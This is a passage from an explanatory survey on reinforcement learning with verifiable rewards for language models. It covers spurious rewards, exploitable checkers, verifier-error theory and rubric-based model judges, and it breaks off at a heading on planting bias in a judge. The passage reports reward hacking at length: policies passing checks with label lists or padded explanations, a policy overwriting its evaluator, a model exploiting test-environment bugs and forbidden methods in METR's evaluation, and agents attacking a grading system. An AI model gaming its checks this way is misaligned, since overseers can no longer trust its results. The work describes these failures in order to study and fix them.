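To see what the Skywork policy had learned, the researchers had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. They attribute this drop, which is 43% of the gain from training, to style. If the rewording also damaged some of the reasoning, that share is too high.

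The low accuracy is less informative than the high reward. AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy, and DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter model didn't meaningfully improve its AIME results. A correct reward might not have taught this policy much either, but the reward would have stayed near zero, and a developer would have seen that training wasn't working.

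### How much of the gain comes from the reward

A better benchmark score after RLVR doesn't prove that the policy learned from the checks. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular model for this research, on several rewards that contain little or no information about the right answer. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

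| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a coin toss for each answer) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but they mostly failed on other model families. Llama and OLMo models changed little or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and OLMo improved substantially only with correct ones.

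A coin toss favours no answer on average, so the improvement must come from elsewhere. In a revised version, Shao and colleagues trace it to the clipping that limits GRPO's updates. With a limit of 20%, for example, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% within a batch, further rewards have no effect but penalties still push it back down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, penalties have no effect but rewards still push it back up. A token that starts at 2% can cross either limit. One that starts at 90% can't rise by 20%, since that would take it to 108%, so clipping can only push it up. Over many updates, the model does more of whatever it already tended to do.

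Before training on spurious rewards, Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After the training, more than 90% of its answers included code. Prompting the model to use code also raised its score, which suggests that writing code helps and isn't just more common on easy questions. But more frequent code use can't explain the whole gain from random rewards. If both success rates stayed the same and every answer used code, accuracy would rise by 11.5 points, about half of that gain.

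Other researchers suspected that the tests were flawed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's pre-training data, and repeats the experiments with random and inverted rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with such rewards activates memorised shortcuts, and looks for the layers responsible. It assumes that questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked, which is part of what it sets out to explain.

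Shao and colleagues' own results give the suspicion some support. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. These differences are uncertain because each AIME year has only 30 problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives an explanation closer to the clipping account. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's answers are, and describes this as a stabilising effect that can't replace a real reward.

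Another criticism is that the starting scores may be too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt, which is easy to try. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant one can sometimes raise its score a lot. If a poor prompt lowered the model's starting score, any training that taught it the expected style of answer would look like progress. These explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the gain.

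These findings cast more doubt on many small studies of RLVR on Qwen models than on DeepSeek's result. R1-Zero, which gained 62 points, was trained from a different and far larger model, and the finished R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its training. DeepSeek had also removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, though Guo and colleagues admit that their filter misses paraphrases. But DeepSeek didn't train the same base model on random rewards, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the checks and how much from habits the model already had. A later summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this kind of run as a control.

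### Goals with and without a check

The questions DeepSeek used show roughly what kinds of answers programs can check: 26,000 mathematics questions with a definite final answer, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. For short answers that may be worded in several ways, they found that a language model comparing the answer with a known solution also resisted hacking well, but this method doesn't work without a known solution.

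Some checks are too slow to run millions of times. Software test suites take so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. R1 improved on DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, by less in software than in mathematics. It fixed 49.2% of the issues in a standard set of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for V3, and scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 39.2%.

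No such program exists for safety, because whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning and on who is asking. In DeepSeek's own tests, without external filters, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of questions and V3 to 17.6%. When the researchers added instructions designed to get round a model's safeguards, the rates rose to 85.9% and 36.4%. They didn't isolate the cause of R1's higher rates, but its correctness rewards didn't measure harm, and its learned safety reward was used for only 400 training steps.

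Guo and colleagues thought it was hard to construct a dependable reward for writing. For tasks without a dependable reward signal, they relied on supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

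## Programmatic rewards turn out to be exploitable (2025–2026)

Answer matching held up in DeepSeek's training partly because it seldom accepts a wrong number. Many other checks are looser. A verifier, which is whatever decides during training whether an answer earns reward, may accept an answer that fails the intended task, such as a program with a bug that the tests miss. Training reinforces these false positives just as it reinforces correct answers.

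### How training reinforces a wrong answer

Suppose a policy writes 16 programs for one question. Two are correct, six are faulty but pass the tests, and eight fail. Half the programs earn a reward, so GRPO gives each passing program an advantage of +1 and each failing one −1, which means three quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to faulty programs.

The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so it would still write three faulty accepted programs for each correct one. If all its programs came to be accepted, the reward the developer sees would rise from 50% to 100%, but true accuracy would rise only from 12.5% to 25%. Training would then stop because every advantage would be zero.

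Actual training moves in small steps, and these favour whichever accepted answer is already more common. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rule for a policy with separate parameters for each prompt and no KL penalty. The logarithm of the ratio between two accepted answers' probabilities changes in proportion to

(π₁ − π₂) · (1 − pass rate)

The table applies this rule to a prompt with three possible answers. The correct one starts at 12.5%, the exploit at 37.5% and a rejected answer at 50%.

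| Share of answers accepted | Correct answers, ideal policy under a KL penalty | Correct answers, small steps | Exploits, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 18.8% | 14.0% | 61.0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 11.6% | 78.4% |
| 99% | 24.8% | 4.7% | 94.3% |

With small steps, true accuracy rises a little and then falls while the reward keeps climbing, as in over-optimisation against a reward model. If the correct answer had started out three times as common as the exploit, the exploit would have ended at 4.7% instead. The outcome therefore depends on both the verifier and what the policy already tends to write.

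### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found false positives in tests of inductive reasoning, where a model must infer a general rule from examples. Each task describes some trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, for instance that trains with a red car go east. Because the same rule can be written in many ways, the usual checker tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly. A list of the labels themselves, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", therefore also passes, although it contains no general rule.

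Helff and colleagues told the two apart by checking each answer again on the same task with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule still works because the red cars are still red, while a list fails because its names no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one. This test needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on closed models.

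They gave each model 250 tasks at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows results for some of the models at the two hardest levels.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Hard tasks truly solved | Shortcuts, medium tasks | Shortcuts, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 3% | 147 | 184 |
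| OLMo 3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | no | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | presumably not | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Shortcuts were more common on harder tasks. In GPT-5 mini they also increased with reasoning effort, from none at low to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some answers were plain lists. Others looked like rules but named individual cars, which makes the shortcut harder to notice.

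Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained with RLVR. Their comparison of released models supports this only weakly, because they had to presume which GPT models had this training, and the models also differ in size, data and length of reasoning. Two OLMo 3 models took no shortcuts despite RLVR. Comparing OLMo 3 with OLMo 3.1 at 32 billion parameters is more informative, since the newer model had the same setup with more RLVR and took 13 shortcuts in total, up from none.

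A training experiment controls for these other differences. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after DPO and trained two copies for about 500 steps, changing only whether the reward came from the original check or the renamed one. With the original check, the reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

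This is good evidence that the loose check caused the shortcuts and that a better check prevents them, though it comes from one run with each check, on one kind of puzzle. In this case, the policy stopped improving at the real task but did not get worse at it.

### Random errors mostly slow learning down

In other experiments, faulty verifiers did little damage. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Some of the studies conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others report complete collapse. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible once one separates random errors from errors that a policy can learn to cause.

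Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so learning depends on J, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7 instead of 1, and learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. When J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

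In some experiments, models tolerate many incorrect rewards. In one that the survey covers, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. When they reversed half the rewards, which makes J zero, the model didn't learn. This suggests that the earlier gain depended on the reward, unlike the gain another Qwen model made on the same test with random rewards.

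The tolerance varies a lot, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of its rewards reversed, even though J was still 0.4. Tolerance also depends on whether errors affect whole groups of answers or individual ones. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered reward on validation tasks by less than 2 points, but reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

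### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

A policy can learn to write a word that reliably makes the verifier accept, but it can't learn to cause random errors, because nothing in the answer predicts them. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who built such triggers into a verifier. When the trigger was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Policies didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy followed the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the policy wrote it before training.

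These triggers are artificial. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built checkers with more realistic flaws. In their task, a set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The policy has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out which features determine each decision and compute the true reward exactly.

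The exact reward falls when an explanation leaves out relevant features or includes irrelevant ones. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation names eight, including those three. It names every relevant feature, but only 3/8 of those it names are relevant. The harmonic mean of these two proportions (1 and 3/8), the standard way to combine them, gives a reward of 0.55. A "sufficiency" check tests only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, so it gives the same explanation a full score.

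Arunkumar and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model the task by supervised fine-tuning, then trained copies for 150 steps with different checkers. They scored the results exactly on 96 new cases.

| What earned reward | Reward by that check after training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 0.731 |
| Exact reward | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
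| Naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The policies in the third and fourth rows learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant features. The checks in these two rows were fixed rules, but they caused much the same problem as reward models that overrate long answers. The padding showed up in the number of features cited, not in the word count, so monitoring length would have missed it.

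The run in the last row went wrong for a different reason. Almost every answer stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps, all answers in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing. Checkers that made random errors weakened learning but didn't produce padding.

In repeat runs with other settings and another model, the sufficiency check always produced a worse policy than exact training did, and in 7 of 10 runs the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the size of the difference varied, and five preregistered attempts to explain the variation failed. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaws are dangerous than of how much harm they will do.

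### Real test suites

False positives in actual test suites are unintended and repeatable. If the tests miss a bug in a program, they miss it every time the policy writes that program. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such errors affect training and preregistered the main predictions and analyses, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a standard collection. In one arm, a program earned reward by passing the problem's original tests, about three on average. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests. Everything else was the same. Zhang trained five models in each arm for 400 steps, then scored them on new problems using the larger test sets.

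The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on strong tests were only 0.20 points better on new problems. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives reached its long-run level in the first steps and didn't grow after that.

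Part of the explanation may be that the stronger tests are imperfect too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned reward from the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and confirmed a bug in only 47.57% of them, though that is still 1,342 rewards for wrong code. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. The main measurements held up in two other model families.

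The result is reassuring for small models, short programs and 400 steps, and Zhang claims no more than that. Helff and colleagues' policy began exploiting its checker after about 250 steps, so a short experiment can miss a problem that appears later. However, when Zhang continued training to twice the original length, false positives did not increase.

### Mistakes shared across prompts

Li and colleagues suggest why some false positives spread and others don't. A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so reinforcing an answer to one question also makes it more likely as an answer to others. If the verifier rejects it on those questions, training makes it less likely again.

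A simple calculation shows the balance. Suppose the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on a fraction u of prompts, and the policy's overall pass rate is V. Before any division by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If the policy writes it equally often everywhere, the average push is

u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

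When the pass rate is 50%, training makes a mistake more common if it earns the reward on 80% of prompts and less common if it earns the reward on only 30%. The pass rate usually rises during training, so a mistake can spread at first and fade later.

Li and colleagues tested this on a network with about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. There were 64 questions and 100 possible answers, so the researchers could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per question, and the researchers varied how many questions shared the same one.

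Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each question had its own wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% and true accuracy was 84.0%, even though the verifier's error rate was the same in both cases. A version with separate parameters for each question showed almost no difference between the two cases, as the explanation predicts.

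The increase from 13% to 16% is not convincing by itself, because it came largely from one of ten runs and the share fell in most of the others. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. Widely shared mistakes ended up more common than isolated ones at every learning rate where training worked, but whether they became more common than before training depended on the learning rate. The formula is also only a first approximation, and Li and colleagues found that it doesn't predict exactly where suppression turns into amplification.

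If the explanation carries over to large models, it accounts for much of the disagreement. Listing labels passed on every task in Helff and colleagues' study, and padding always satisfied the sufficiency check. The buggy programs in Zhang's study had no common form, and all 55 in the largest group were different. Random errors don't favour any answer consistently enough for a policy to learn it.

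A developer who can't fix every flaw should therefore start with the mistakes a model makes on many prompts. In the multiplication task, patches that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot tell from the training data whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers unless they have some further information about which answers are correct. The proof compares a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same answers, probabilities and updates. Any test that uses only these data must therefore flag a problem equally often in both cases.

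A rising reward also does not show that a model is giving more correct answers. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while wrong answers rise from 20% to 45% of those accepted, the proportion of all answers that are correct falls from 48% to 44%. Moya and colleagues show that the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows when updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers even more. A higher share can also lead to further growth, since common mistakes contribute more to each update.

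They proved that no correction based on the record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted mistakes without making correct answers less likely. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to adjust the updates. In an experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed this.

The proof assumes that the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. In practice, a person who reads an accepted program or runs it on new inputs supplies the missing information. The theorem doesn't establish how many such audits a developer needs, but it does show that logging more data from the same verifier can't replace them.

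### Following the format and ignoring the request

Some checks measure only part of the task even when they make no errors. Tülu 3 and many later models were trained on explicit instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, examined what happens to the rest of the answer. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers also asked for exactly five numbers in the answer, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this full marks, but the judges gave it 2.00.

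To see whether training causes this, they used GRPO on five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages for new prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Reward for satisfying constraints | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| The same with a likelihood bonus | 34.64% | 4.59 |

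Quality fell in all five configurations. It was also lower after RLVR than after DPO in three matched pairs of released OLMo 3 models, though those models had trained on other tasks at the same time. So a higher score on IFEval or a similar benchmark, such as Tülu 3 achieved, doesn't show that the answers became more useful.

The bonus in the last row depends on how likely the reference policy is to write the answer when the prompt contains only the request. Rewarding this likelihood without limit failed because policies wrote repetitive, very predictable text. Yoon and colleagues instead gave a small bonus when the likelihood fell within a set range, and no reward at all when it was above that range. The range was set by two of the reference policy's own answers, one written with the constraints and one without. This protected quality but lost more than half of the gain in satisfied constraints.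 The fix also relies on a learned model of what a normal answer looks like, which a purely programmatic reward was meant to avoid.

### Consequences beyond the task

A policy can also tamper with the tests instead of writing a program that happens to pass weak ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes experiments in which a policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. In one, the Phi-4-mini model ended up overwriting the evaluator in 99.9% of its answers and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another, the result varied from run to run, and only two of eight policies trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to hack.

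The greater worry is that a policy that has learned to cheat will misbehave elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported that hacking in a developer's production training environments generalised into broader misalignment. Zhang notes that this result depends on the behaviour being understood as cheating. The faulty MBPP programs look like honest attempts, so rewarding them may not have the same effect, though Zhang didn't test this.

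False positives also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's software tasks, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup.

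| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation doesn't establish that RLVR caused the behaviour, but it shows how much a result can depend on whether someone recognises the false positives. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), reporting on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as part of an effort to learn how to exploit the system that graded them.

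### Finding and patching flaws

A flaw in a checking program is easier to fix than one in a reward model. A developer can read the code, reproduce the error and patch it, and the patch works on every similar answer. A reward model's flaw is spread over its parameters, and training on more comparisons may not remove it.

Developers can also look for flaws in a checker before training begins. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) did this by fuzzing, which means testing a program with many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote checkers with typical bugs, along with stricter versions, and tested both on generated wrong answers. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong calls to software tools and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none.

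Adding the checks one at a time showed which repairs mattered most. A mathematics checker that accepted the first number it found passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more precisely reduced it to zero. For programs, checking returned values instead of printed text reduced false positives from 55 to 26 out of 100, and then adding hidden tests eliminated the rest.

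The drop to zero is not surprising, since Ray had planted the bugs and written the strict versions to exclude them. Ray also didn't train a language model. A test of existing open-source tools is more informative. One mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's stricter standard counted as wrong. Another accepted none, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test cases, while the first could read 90.

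Zhang's study provides a way to find weak spots with less compute when a stronger test suite is available. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The problems with the most such programs were largely the ones that later produced false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80).

Patches can introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi report an attempt to have language models write additional tests for software problems, in which 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. They also find that rule-based answer checkers in mathematics mostly err by being too strict. The answers these checkers accept are correct at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. A developer who tightens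 a check therefore has to measure how often it rejects correct answers as well as how often it accepts wrong ones.

No patch helps with requirements that a check leaves out or that no program can test. Even a formally verified proof establishes only the statement as written, which may not be the intended problem. Software tests have another gap, because they can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this gap affects a policy that judges whether programs are correct. The policy can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm, or answer "correct", which a test can't confirm.

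Suppose the reward is b for answering "correct", which is not checked, and r for a valid failing input, which the policy finds with probability p. On a buggy program, answering "correct" always yields b, while looking for the bug yields p · r on average, so training should favour looking for the bug when p · r is greater than b. One of their models had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning. With r = 1, training should therefore favour looking for the bug if b = 0.5, but falsely answering "correct" if b = 0.9.

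In their experiments, no run that began above this threshold produced a policy that almost always gave the false verdict. Some runs that began slightly below it also recovered, because training made the policy better at finding bugs. But raising the reward for bugs too far caused the opposite error. When p · r was three times b, two models labelled only about half of the correct programs as correct.

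## Rubrics and model judges take over where no program can check (2025–2026)

A program can check the length of a piece of medical advice, but not whether the advice is sound. For such tasks, developers write a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain, and have a language model check each answer against it. The resulting score is called a rubric reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of guiding training with a fixed set of written principles. Newer rubrics, however, are specific to each prompt.

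### From a checklist to a number

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge decides, yes or no, whether each criterion holds. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version, an answer earns the weight of every good property it has and every bad property it avoids:

reward = weight earned / total weight

Negative weights count by their size, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

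Suppose a parent asks about a seriously ill baby. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to its one vital criterion, sending the parent to hospital at once, and a weight of 1 to each of seven minor criteria, such as a reminder about fluids. An answer that meets all seven minor criteria but not the vital one scores 7/12, or 0.58, while an answer that meets only the vital one scores 5/12, or 0.42.

If half the answers in a GRPO group omit the hospital and half mention it, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.083. The answers that omit it get an advantage of +1, and those that mention it get −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this small difference in score trains the model toward the worse answers as strongly as a large one would.

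Raising the vital criterion's weight to 8 would reverse the order of these two answers. But training also depends on how easily the policy can meet each criterion. A small model can easily add a one-sentence reminder about fluids, but it may lack the clinical reasoning needed to recognise an emergency. The policy can therefore raise its reward fastest by meeting the minor criteria, even when the vital one is worth more than all of them together.

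### A judge that writes out its reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an evaluation before it gives a verdict. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek (2026) reports using one to train a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Simple rules and test cases still supply the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced conventional scalar reward models, which need a lot of human labelling, with rubrics and the generative reward model.

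DeepSeek uses the policy itself as the judge, training it with reinforcement learning to write and to judge at the same time. According to DeepSeek, this lets the judge use the policy's reasoning ability and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. DeepSeek also claims that it results in "highly robust scoring", but the passage includes no test of that claim, such as a comparison with an independent judge as training continues.

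A judge that shares all its parameters with the policy improves along with it, so it is less likely to be given answers too advanced for it to assess. But it may also share the policy's mistakes. If the policy rates a false argument as correct, it may reward itself for making it. In Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, reward models with the same pre-training already shared many errors.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards, mainly for medical advice, provides some indirect evidence. After training made a policy's advice worse, a judge from the training judge's model family recorded a smaller decline than an unrelated judge did. The experiment didn't use a policy as its own judge, but it suggests that a developer should use a different model to check a policy that judges itself.

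Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative judge can work through a problem before scoring an answer, and a developer can read its criteria and reasons. But it is still a network that learned from data, and reinforcement learning uses only its final score.

### A weak judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a policy optimises such a judge's score. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judges.

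On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false positives.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

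| Field | Training judge | Rejected share at the first check | Rejected share by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the credit the policy was newly learning to earn was undeserved. That share can rise because the policy exploits the judge more or because it has run out of real improvements. Either way, further training was doing little good. The panel's reward levelled off while the weak judge's kept climbing.

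The medical answers also got worse on a separate test, HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 at the last check and was still rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the 7-billion-parameter one. However, Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each configuration, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

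They also had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and grouped the explanations into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge credited an answer that met only some of them, such as one that gave a drug's dose but not its main risk. In 34.6%, the judge credited a claim or supporting detail that the answer never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted something related to the criterion instead of what it required.

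GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but each type's share of the errors was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A developer could reduce the first type by splitting compound criteria. The other types depend more on how accurately the judge reads.

### A warning that needs no second judge

Consulting three leading models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy, which they call the self-internalisation gap. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

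gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it is given the rubric, which suggests that it has learned the rubric's criteria.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, both peaked midway through training, while the training judge's reward was highest at or near the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. But the gap and the panel's reward both measure agreement with the rubric, so neither can be used to find faults in the rubric.

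### A strong judge can apply an incomplete rubric correctly

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it had no rubric. The panel also rated several qualities of the answers from 1 to 7.

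| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The researchers think the rubrics' contents explain this. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that rewarded verified correctness or the absence of something undesirable. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

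The imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every way it could mislead. This evidence is only correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it further in science, but judges without a rubric still preferred the science policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model only 37.6% of the time.

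*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated this comparison with other models in four fields. The table shows how often judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal in medicine appears with both judges, and criteria written by physicians support it. In science, the two judges disagree almost completely, so a rubric-free verdict depends heavily on which model is the judge. In writing, rubric training seems to have helped. The problem is therefore serious where one decision matters more than the rest of the answer, but it doesn't affect every open-ended task.

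### Planting a bias in the judge

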